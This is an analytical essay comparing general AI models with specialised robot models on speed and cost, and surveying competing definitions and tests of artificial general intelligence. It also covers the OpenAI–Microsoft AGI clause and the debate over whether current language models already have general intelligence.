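Even with good controls, general models are much slower than the best robot models. When Generalist announced GEN-1.5, it showed the robot taking a piece of paper off a bowl, without being told to, so that it could put a block inside. The next day Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could also get the block into the covered bowl, but it took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model. Astra took four minutes for three bottles, or 80 seconds each.

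The cost is also high. Standing three bottles upright with Astra costs about $13, so the $499 that 1X charges for a month of its NEO robot would cover doing it about 39 times. Fakti.bg reports that with some models, each completed LADDER task costs more than $6 on average. A small robot model like π0 can run on a consumer graphics card, so someone who owns the card pays little more than the price of electricity for each attempt.

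But the robot model first needs training for the job. Skild estimates that collecting demonstrations for a new task can take a person 50 to 100 hours. At $20 an hour, 50 hours of work costs $1,000, which would pay for nearly 80 of Astra's attempts at the bottles. So a general model could already be cheaper for a job that comes up a few dozen times and doesn't have to be quick, but it is completely impractical for one that a factory repeats every 50 seconds.

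### Will general models replace robot models?

Some researchers expect general models to take over from dedicated systems. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that it is "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Isola concedes that robots controlled by a language model still perform far worse than those controlled by dedicated systems, but he suspects that the delays and unreliability can be overcome.

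Isola's more interesting argument is that general language models could help robots spread faster. At present, companies mostly customise a model for each type of robot, which makes deployment slow. A language model in the cloud isn't tied to one type, so a robot's owner would only have to give the model access to the robot's sensors and motors. He notes that hackers might use the same access. The argument is a good reply to Skild's view that robots will arrive one deployment at a time, but only if the model is reliable. Much of the work in a deployment goes into making the robot dependable at one job, and a model that completes 61 out of 100 trials doesn't remove that work.

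Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra will not "just take over everything", because it is too slow and doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. The models in Anthropic's tests were 200 to 400 times too slow to control a robot that has to balance. If the delay halved every year, models would take about eight years to become fast enough. An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while it waits for the model's next command, so the delay matters much less unless something else in the scene moves.

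A general model can also get around its slowness by writing fast code in advance, as in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, or by calling fast software, as in HomeBody. It could then make trained robot models unnecessary without controlling a motor directly. This is probably the most promising route for general models, but so far it has worked better for planning and finding objects than for handling objects. For example, Sunday's trained robot folds garments in strangers' homes with 99% success, while no general model could get a garment into a simulated washing machine.

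## Definitions of artificial general intelligence

The best language models can prove theorems, but none of the nine that Artificial Analysis tested put any laundry into a simulated washing machine. Whether such a model is AGI depends on the definition, and the term has had at least two meanings almost from the start. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations, which would include physical work such as driving and lifting. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently thought of the term in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). He and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which doesn't require a body.

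### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A program that drafts contracts better than any lawyer isn't highly autonomous if a lawyer still has to check every page. The charter doesn't specify whether a system must outperform average workers or the best ones, or whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.

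Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar test that settles the last point. An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is an AI (Fletcher and Khan, *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Mann's threshold is passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. He calls AI that meets this threshold "transformative AI" and avoids the term AGI.

The charter doesn't mention physical skill either, but cleaning, nursing and building are all economically valuable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include such work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure was always weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, and the company has robotics staff again. On a literal reading, a system without a body could still qualify as AGI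 if more than half of paid work can be done at a desk.

If progress is measured by economic value, an AI could take over one profession after another and never reach half of the economy's paid work. Once it took over translation, for example, translation would become cheap and make up a smaller share of that work, and people would move into whatever the AI still couldn't do. Fixing the list of jobs at some date would solve this, but the charter doesn't give a date. Morris and colleagues also object that a system has to be deployed before it can produce economic value. Laws or public opposition might keep a very capable system out of work, and it would be strange to call it less intelligent for that reason.

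In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI, so the charter's definition is still the standard for testing claims.

### AGI as a contract term

Until that same month, AGI also had a legal role in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, a major shareholder. According to reporting by The Information, relayed in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. OpenAI could have reached the threshold sooner by raising its prices, or later because a rival sold an equally good model for less. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" the profit. If the company only had to add up income and costs, meeting the threshold was more or less a matter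 of time.

In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement didn't say what definition the panel would use. The agreement of April 2026, which Microsoft (2026) summarised without mentioning AGI at all, removed the dependence on it:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
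|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
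| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | Nobody |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce AGI. These terms were still in force in October 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the three months to September, through cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. That share is reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed this figure.

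Under the old terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel confirmed AGI, so it stood to gain from the claim and Microsoft stood to lose. Since April 2026, OpenAI's executives have been able to say that AGI has arrived without changing what the company owes. Greg Brockman, its president, said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. Later claims are therefore less suspect as a way out of a contract, but they are also easier to make because no panel will check them, and OpenAI still has customers and investors to impress.

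### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive ability rather than economics, as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on another, the two puzzles probably measure the same ability.

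Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten abilities worth 10 points each. They published scores for two OpenAI models, both of which newer models have long since replaced:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
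| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

The total is a simple sum:

$$\text{AGI score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le 10$$

Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Each of the ten abilities is worth at most 10 points, so a system must get full marks in all of them to reach 100%. Below 100%, strengths in some abilities can make up for weaknesses in others. A system could score 90% without being able to form lasting memories, so that score would not mean it was nine-tenths of the way to AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing memories, and the zero is more informative.

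The total also depends on how the test divides the mind into abilities. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 was weak in all of them. If they counted as one ability, scored at their average, GPT-5's total would have been about 65%. This doesn't invalidate the total, because the division follows an established theory and wasn't invented to make a point about AI. But it is a good reason not to read much into a difference of a few points.

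The framework specifies kinds of tasks but not the exact questions, so anyone can test a model by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means that two assessors may disagree. The framework excludes motor skills and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure mental ability regardless of a system's body or sensors. They also say that a score does not directly predict how much work an AI could automate.

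### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reject the idea of a single finish line. They grade performance in five levels, above a zero level for things like calculators that are not AI:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
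| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A system counts as general if it reaches a given level of performance on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" and said that nobody had yet achieved "Competent AGI". They think that the Competent level best matches most earlier definitions, but that OpenAI's charter better fits the Exceptional level. "AGI" may therefore mean a system that is as good as the median skilled worker or one that is better than 99% of skilled workers.

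These percentiles are harder to reach than they look because the comparison is with skilled adults. A chess program that beats half of all adults may be quite bad, since most adults barely play. To be Competent at chess, it has to beat half of the people who have learned the game.

A system's level also depends on what "most" means. If it means more than half, the level is determined by the system's performance on the middle task when all tasks are ranked from its worst to its best. A system could be useless at 40% of tasks and still be an Expert AGI, as long as it had the ability to learn, which Morris and colleagues treat as a prerequisite.

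They do not require a system to have a body or physical skills to count as AGI, though they think physical skills make it more general. The system also does not have to be in use, as long as it has been shown to be able to do the tasks.

This scheme has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general, so a system that is expert at a third of all tasks fits neither well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore propose five grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the fourth of which is success in most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts the two approaches. Grades of breadth would be an improvement, but they don't define what counts as a domain.

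### A profile with no total

Gaps in a system's abilities count much more heavily against it in Google DeepMind's newer framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

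The system first attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Its developers have not seen the tasks, and an outside party has audited them. A representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education then attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats in each of the ten faculties. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

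There is no official pass mark, but Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That undersells it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one high-school graduate in 11 would meet the standard, although it sounds like ordinary human ability.

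The framework is ambiguous about how much physical ability counts. It lists motor control, including control of "robotic actuators", under generation, alongside writing, speaking and using a computer. If testers averaged the tasks within that faculty, a model that writes fluently could score well without being able to move anything. Testing motor control separately would reveal an obvious gap in every language model without a good robot harness.

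Burnell and colleagues favour testing a model together with its harness, including any built-in tools, because people use the whole system. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. They partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools. This would work for a web search, but it is hard to see how it could work for HomeBody's grasping software.

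The framework's published profiles describe hypothetical systems. According to the framework, existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so nobody could have reliably completed a profile when the framework came out.

### Learning efficiently

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from that practice. He thinks that lists of abilities measure the wrong thing. Fletcher and Khan explain that he objects to ordinary tests because developers can "buy" a high score with enough data.

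Chollet's formula for intelligence is roughly the skill a system shows on tasks its experience did not prepare it for, divided by the built-in knowledge and practice it needed. If two programs play a card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure, unless its programmer wrote the winning strategy into it, which would count as built-in knowledge. MolmoAct would score badly because it did well only on the kitchen tasks it had trained on.

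Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given its prior knowledge. This is the right thing to measure in a robot that has to cope with a new chore, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure it in language models. However, the definition sets no threshold for how much intelligence makes an AGI. A person's efficiency is the psychologically plausible threshold, but measuring a language model's prior knowledge would require knowing what is in its training data and how much of that helps with the task.

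Efficiency also can't be all that people mean by AGI. A system that could do every human job, but had needed a million years of simulated practice for each, would score very poorly on efficiency, yet few of the workers it replaced would deny that it was generally capable. Murray Shanahan, another AI researcher, suggests a definition that is easier to apply: AGI is AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. This definition still requires learning but penalises slow learning less heavily.

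### Tests that need a body

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the best-known physical test in 2010, which is to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The machine has to find the coffee and cups and work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine, all without spilling anything. Skild's S1 has made pour-over coffee, but that doesn't count as a pass because it was first shown a video of a person doing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, proposed a stricter version in which the machine works as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The other four of his five proposed tasks, such as understanding a film and writing a long program without bugs, don't require a body.

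In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested a test based on employment. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying that systems with human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". The test resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it is stricter because it isn't limited to "most" work, so a system that can't lay bricks or change a dressing fails. It is also easier in one way, because a system only has to perform the tasks, not outperform the people who do them now.

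The forecasting site Metaculus needed criteria its staff could judge, so that people could predict when AGI would arrive. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* requires a single system to pass several tests. The system must pass as human in a conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and be highly competent in diverse fields. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions. The testers may supply suitable robot hands, so this test measures how well the system controls them.

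A single demonstration of the assembly is enough, which makes the question easy to resolve, but like a video of one clean run, it doesn't show how reliably the system can do the task. A company could also train a system for exactly these tests. The conversation is the hardest part to prepare for, because judges can ask anything, but the model car shows only that the system can follow assembly instructions. Wozniak's random kitchen is harder to train for in this way, at least if somebody else picks the kitchen.

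### The definitions side by side

| Definition or test | What it measures | Threshold | Body needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work | Autonomous, and better than humans at most of it | Not stated |
| OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, 2023 (as reported) | Profit | $100 billion | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities, added up | 100%, the level of a well-educated adult | No |
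| Morris and colleagues | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Five levels; "Competent" is the 50th percentile of skilled adults | No, but it adds generality |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties, kept separate | None official; any serious weakness counts against generality | Unclear |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | None | Depends on the tasks chosen |
| Wozniak's coffee test | One chore in a strange kitchen | A cup of coffee | Yes |
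| Nilsson's employment test | Tasks people get paid for | Ability to perform them | Yes |
| Metaculus | Several separate tests | One success at building the model car, plus the other tests | Yes |

### One system, several verdicts

To see how much the choice matters, take an invented system with the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list. It has full marks in eight of them, where it also beats 90% of skilled adults. In the remaining two, sight and hearing, it gets 5% of the marks. Treat the ten as separate, although in practice they overlap. Its average is

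$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 81\%$$

and its minimum is 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues would report 81%, which looks impressive but isn't AGI. A reader who ignored the official threshold and decided that 80% was close enough would get the opposite answer. Anyone who judged by the weakest ability would say that the system isn't close.

For paid work, the ten scores are not enough. One also has to know which abilities each job uses. Suppose that every paid task requires *k* different abilities, that all combinations are equally common and equally well paid, and that the system outperforms people whenever a task needs neither sight nor hearing. The share of paid work it can do is then

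$$S(k) = \frac{(10-k)(9-k)}{90}$$

With two abilities per task this is 62%, and with three it is 47%. The same system therefore meets the charter's "most" in the first case but not in the second. The formula also works for the levels of Morris and colleagues if one reads the result as a share of cognitive tasks. With three abilities per task, the system fails at 53% of tasks and does not reach even the lowest level.

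| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten abilities, 100% needed | 81% | Not AGI |
| Weakest ability must reach the human median | 5% of the marks | Not AGI |
| Most cognitive tasks, one ability each | 80% of tasks | Expert AGI |
| Most cognitive tasks, three abilities each | 47% of tasks | Below Emerging |
| Most paid work, two abilities per task | 62% of pay | AGI |
| The same, if a third of all pay is for physical work | 41% of pay | Not AGI |
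| Most whole jobs, each made up of five two-ability tasks | 9% of jobs | Not AGI |

The last row assumes that the tasks within a job are independent, so the system can do all five with probability $0.62^5$. Tasks within a real job are more alike than independence implies, so the true figure would be higher. The table omits Chollet's measure because the scores don't measure how the system acquired its skills.

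None of these rules is obviously right. The average hides gaps that could make a system useless in practice. The minimum seems safer, but under that rule a person who is both deaf and blind would lack general intelligence, which is absurd. People with such disabilities often find other ways to do a task, and an AI might too. Share of paid work allows for this because any way of doing the work counts, but it makes intelligence depend on the labour market.

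### Whether generality is the right goal

One response to this disagreement is to stop using the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI and that policy should track specific dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level virology and sophisticated cyberattacks. A system that can't fold clothes might not qualify as AGI but could still threaten national security. This is sensible advice for governments, but it doesn't settle whether AGI already exists.

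Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, go further and argue that general intelligence isn't a coherent target. Their main premise is that humans aren't general. Evolution equipped people for a fairly narrow set of problems, such as walking, handling objects and understanding each other, and people notice only the problems they can solve. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, not objectively, since ordinary software beats him easily.

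They then require a definition to be feasible and consistent, and progress towards meeting it to be measurable. Definitions that demand skill at everything are not feasible, because a system with limited resources can't be good at an unlimited number of tasks. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent, because they apply the word "general" to something that isn't general. The definition in OpenAI's charter fails the measurement requirement, because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks.

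Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every possible environment. Hassabis argues that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that with the resources people do have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

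Each side is right about a different claim. Hassabis's idealised brain gives little evidence of what real brains can learn in a lifetime. But the "tiny sliver" is a small concession, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. Failing to predict a fair coin, for example, doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem depends on averaging over all those patternless problems, so it doesn't rule out a method that does well on most of the problems people care about.

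Their resource argument is better, since training a system for one job can leave it less capacity for others. But broad training can also make a system better at a narrow job, as training on web images and text did for RT-2.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about wording. A general hospital doesn't treat every illness equally well, yet people don't call its name a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that semantics matter when a whole field takes the term as its goal, because researchers may imitate humans when they could build something more useful. This is a fair warning about what to build, but it doesn't show that "as broadly capable as a person" is meaningless, and most of the definitions in the table mean roughly that.

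As an alternative, they propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. This is easier to measure than skill at everything, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and that is about as hard as deciding what "most economically valuable work" includes. The proposal does make sense of LeCun's reply to Musk about the eight-year-old. The reply fits the paper well as a claim about adaptability, but it would be hard to reconcile with the paper as a claim about generality, because the paper denies that humans are general.

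## The argument that language models already have general intelligence

The best-known academic argument that AGI already exists is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that *Nature* invited and published in February. It starts from the assumption that humans have general intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues deny. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher and Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning. Their co-authors are the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

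Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. GPT-4 was the leading model then, and Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it at 27%, so the essay's standard for general intelligence must have been much lower than theirs.

### The argument step by step

The *Nature* argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
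2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We attribute it to other people because it best explains what they say and do.
4. The same inference applies to machines.
5. Current language models behave in ways that would justify the inference if a person did the same.
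6. So current language models have general intelligence.

Breadth here means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. There is no exact cutoff, so Chen and colleagues rely on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

For step 5 they sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson summarises for their university, UC San Diego:

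| Tier | What belongs in it | Met by current models, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not needed, since few people meet it |

The first tier is hard to dispute. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans. The third tier seems less remote since a Riemann proof was announced in November. Most of the disagreement is about the second tier and what it implies.

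### Which gaps matter

Step 1 matters less than it seems. Chen told Johnson that current models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence", and someone who thinks no human is truly general could still accept that comparison. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the comparison because human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so models may have it in one sense and not in another. It adds that people often use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which Chen and colleagues explicitly don't.

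The four exclusions in step 2 are sensible, since no person is perfect or knows every field. But they apply only to gaps that ordinary people also have. In the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing memories. Most people can't prove theorems, but nearly everyone can remember next week what they learned today, so that zero is more than a lack of perfection.

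Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their tiers are easier to meet. Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions are a small sample of cognitive tasks, and "almost all" would also include learning a new job over several months. A reader could accept that models have passed the first two tiers and still deny that the models meet the definition.

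Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, says the standard also shifts. He points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics ask for one human ability, control of a body.

### Behaviour as evidence

We infer that other people understand things from their conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want machines judged the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that behaviour can't be enough. A program that looked up its answers in an enormous table, with a sensible reply to every possible conversation, would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

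Such a table could never exist. If a conversation runs to 300 words and each word could be any of ten, the table needs 10³⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but an inference to the best explanation requires only that intelligence account for the behaviour better than the other explanations that might be true. The look-up table isn't one of those, because we know that language models aren't tables of this kind.

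Maudlin's second objection is better. An inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is real fruit, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing fakes. The same idea in terms of probability is

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)}$$

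where *I* means that the system is intelligent and *B* is its behaviour. Suppose an intelligent system would write a good essay nine times in ten. If an unintelligent one could do it once in a thousand attempts, a good essay multiplies the odds of intelligence by 900. If an unintelligent system that had trained on millions of essays could do it half the time, the essay multiplies the odds by only 1.8. So one can apply the same rule to a student and a model, as step 4 demands, and still draw different conclusions from the same essay. What would be convincing from a model is behaviour that its training data makes no easier, such as solving a problem that nobody had solved.

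In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes when only the human mind is one. We don't fully know how the mind works, he says, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising next-token prediction, which in his view explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. He thinks establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

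No machine could pass that test, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. "Next-token prediction" describes what training rewards. It doesn't explain how a trained network gets from a question to a proof, just as knowing that evolution rewards reproduction doesn't explain how somebody solves an equation. Vannacci concedes that the steps inside a model are hard to retrace.

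Some of the evidence comes from research on the inner workings of the networks. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a philosopher who has reviewed this research with Raphaël Millière cites studies of the circuits that models use to pick up new patterns from a prompt. He thinks it would be a strain to explain these circuits as blending remembered examples. But he also cites evidence against the idea that models have a systematic picture of the world, and he is less confident about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues are.

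### Mimicry and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks the argument goes wrong earlier, in its definition of intelligence. If "cognitive tasks" are tasks that require intelligence, defining intelligence by them is circular. The definition is also too broad, since a clever imitation would satisfy it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to rule out pyrite.

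Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. He regards skill at mathematics or science as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. He says computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not to their meaning, so better training can only improve their imitation of intelligence. He compares AI with stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the trick, because we know what kind of methods magicians use.

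Whether the comparison works depends on what sort of thing intelligence is. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated chess move is a chess move, and it can beat you. Feser needs intelligence to be like the storm. His argument for this is that a system which processes only the form of symbols can't grasp meaning, but neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to meanings, so he owes an explanation of why people are different. (He offers one in his books, which defend a traditional, non-mechanical view of the mind.)

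One of Feser's readers asked whether there is anything computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Another replied that Feser's point isn't about how well computers can imitate intelligence. On that reading, no test result could count for or against his view, and his objection doesn't affect claims about what computers can do. A system that met the definition in OpenAI's charter would put the same people out of work whether or not it understood any concepts.

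### Does one ability predict the others?

Chen and colleagues say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models provide. This is true, but weak evidence is good enough for people partly because their abilities tend to go together. When somebody wins a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, for example, we also assume that they can follow a recipe and remember an appointment.

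The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904, and the "general factor", or *g*, is the single score that best sums up the pattern. To find it, researchers give many people the same tests, put all the scores on a common scale, and calculate the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. They then look for a second combination, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the amounts of variation that the *K* combinations capture, the general factor's share is

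$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_K}$$

In people, this share is typically 40% to 60%. It describes test scores, and psychologists still disagree about whether any single thing in the brain causes it.

David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same calculation with language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers hadn't tested every model on every benchmark, so he had only 246 of the 546 possible scores. For 19 models, he had complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In those results, the first combination captured 4.5 of the 5 units of variation, or 90%.

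Some of this is an effect of time. Newer models are better at everything, just as a test given to children of all ages would make their abilities look more closely linked than they are. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend, and also looked separately at models from the same period:

| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
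| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The drop from 92% to 77% is the "fall" in the paper's title. Krakauer attributes it to AI companies first all training bigger versions of the same design, then beginning to specialise in reasoning, coding or tool use. That is plausible, but two groups of seven models are very little evidence for it. For the period after September 2024, he had only four models with enough scores, too few for a statistical test. His tests do confirm a general factor in every set of models large enough to check, and never a second factor.

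Krakauer also argues that models trade one skill against another. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. If a model is better at science than its general level predicts, it has to be worse than predicted at something else. When the leftovers vary about equally, this forces the average correlation to be

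$$\bar r = -\frac{1}{K-1} = -\frac{1}{4}$$

for five benchmarks, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off. The particular pairings may be more informative, since mathematics still went with science (+0.59) and arithmetic with programming (+0.53).

The general factor gives Chen and colleagues some support, because a model that does well on one written test will probably do well on others. But it doesn't show that the models' abilities are broad, because it describes how scores rise and fall together and would be just as large if every model were bad at all five tests. The benchmarks also consist of written problems with answers that a computer can check, so they leave out much of what people do, including remembering things from one week to the next. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a person can remember appointments, but it would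 have been misleading evidence that GPT-5 could.

One can also measure generality without assuming that there is a general factor. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define it as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model *M* does on task *t*, and *Q* is how much each task counts. They recommend this partly because scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predicted which models people preferred or which did best at practical language tasks. In these terms, Chen and colleagues disagree with their critics about *Q*. Current models do very well if *Q* gives most weight to questions and answers in text, but much worse if it gives more weight to learning over months or handling objects.

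### Skill bought with training data

Krakauer's paper describes an earlier study in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor of about 66% in 591 models but called it "achievement" rather than intelligence. They thought the models had a great deal of learned knowledge but showed little ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. This fits Chollet's complaint that developers can raise a model's skill by adding training data. If so, the expert tier reflects how much training the models have had, and they might be much less intelligent than a person with the same scores.

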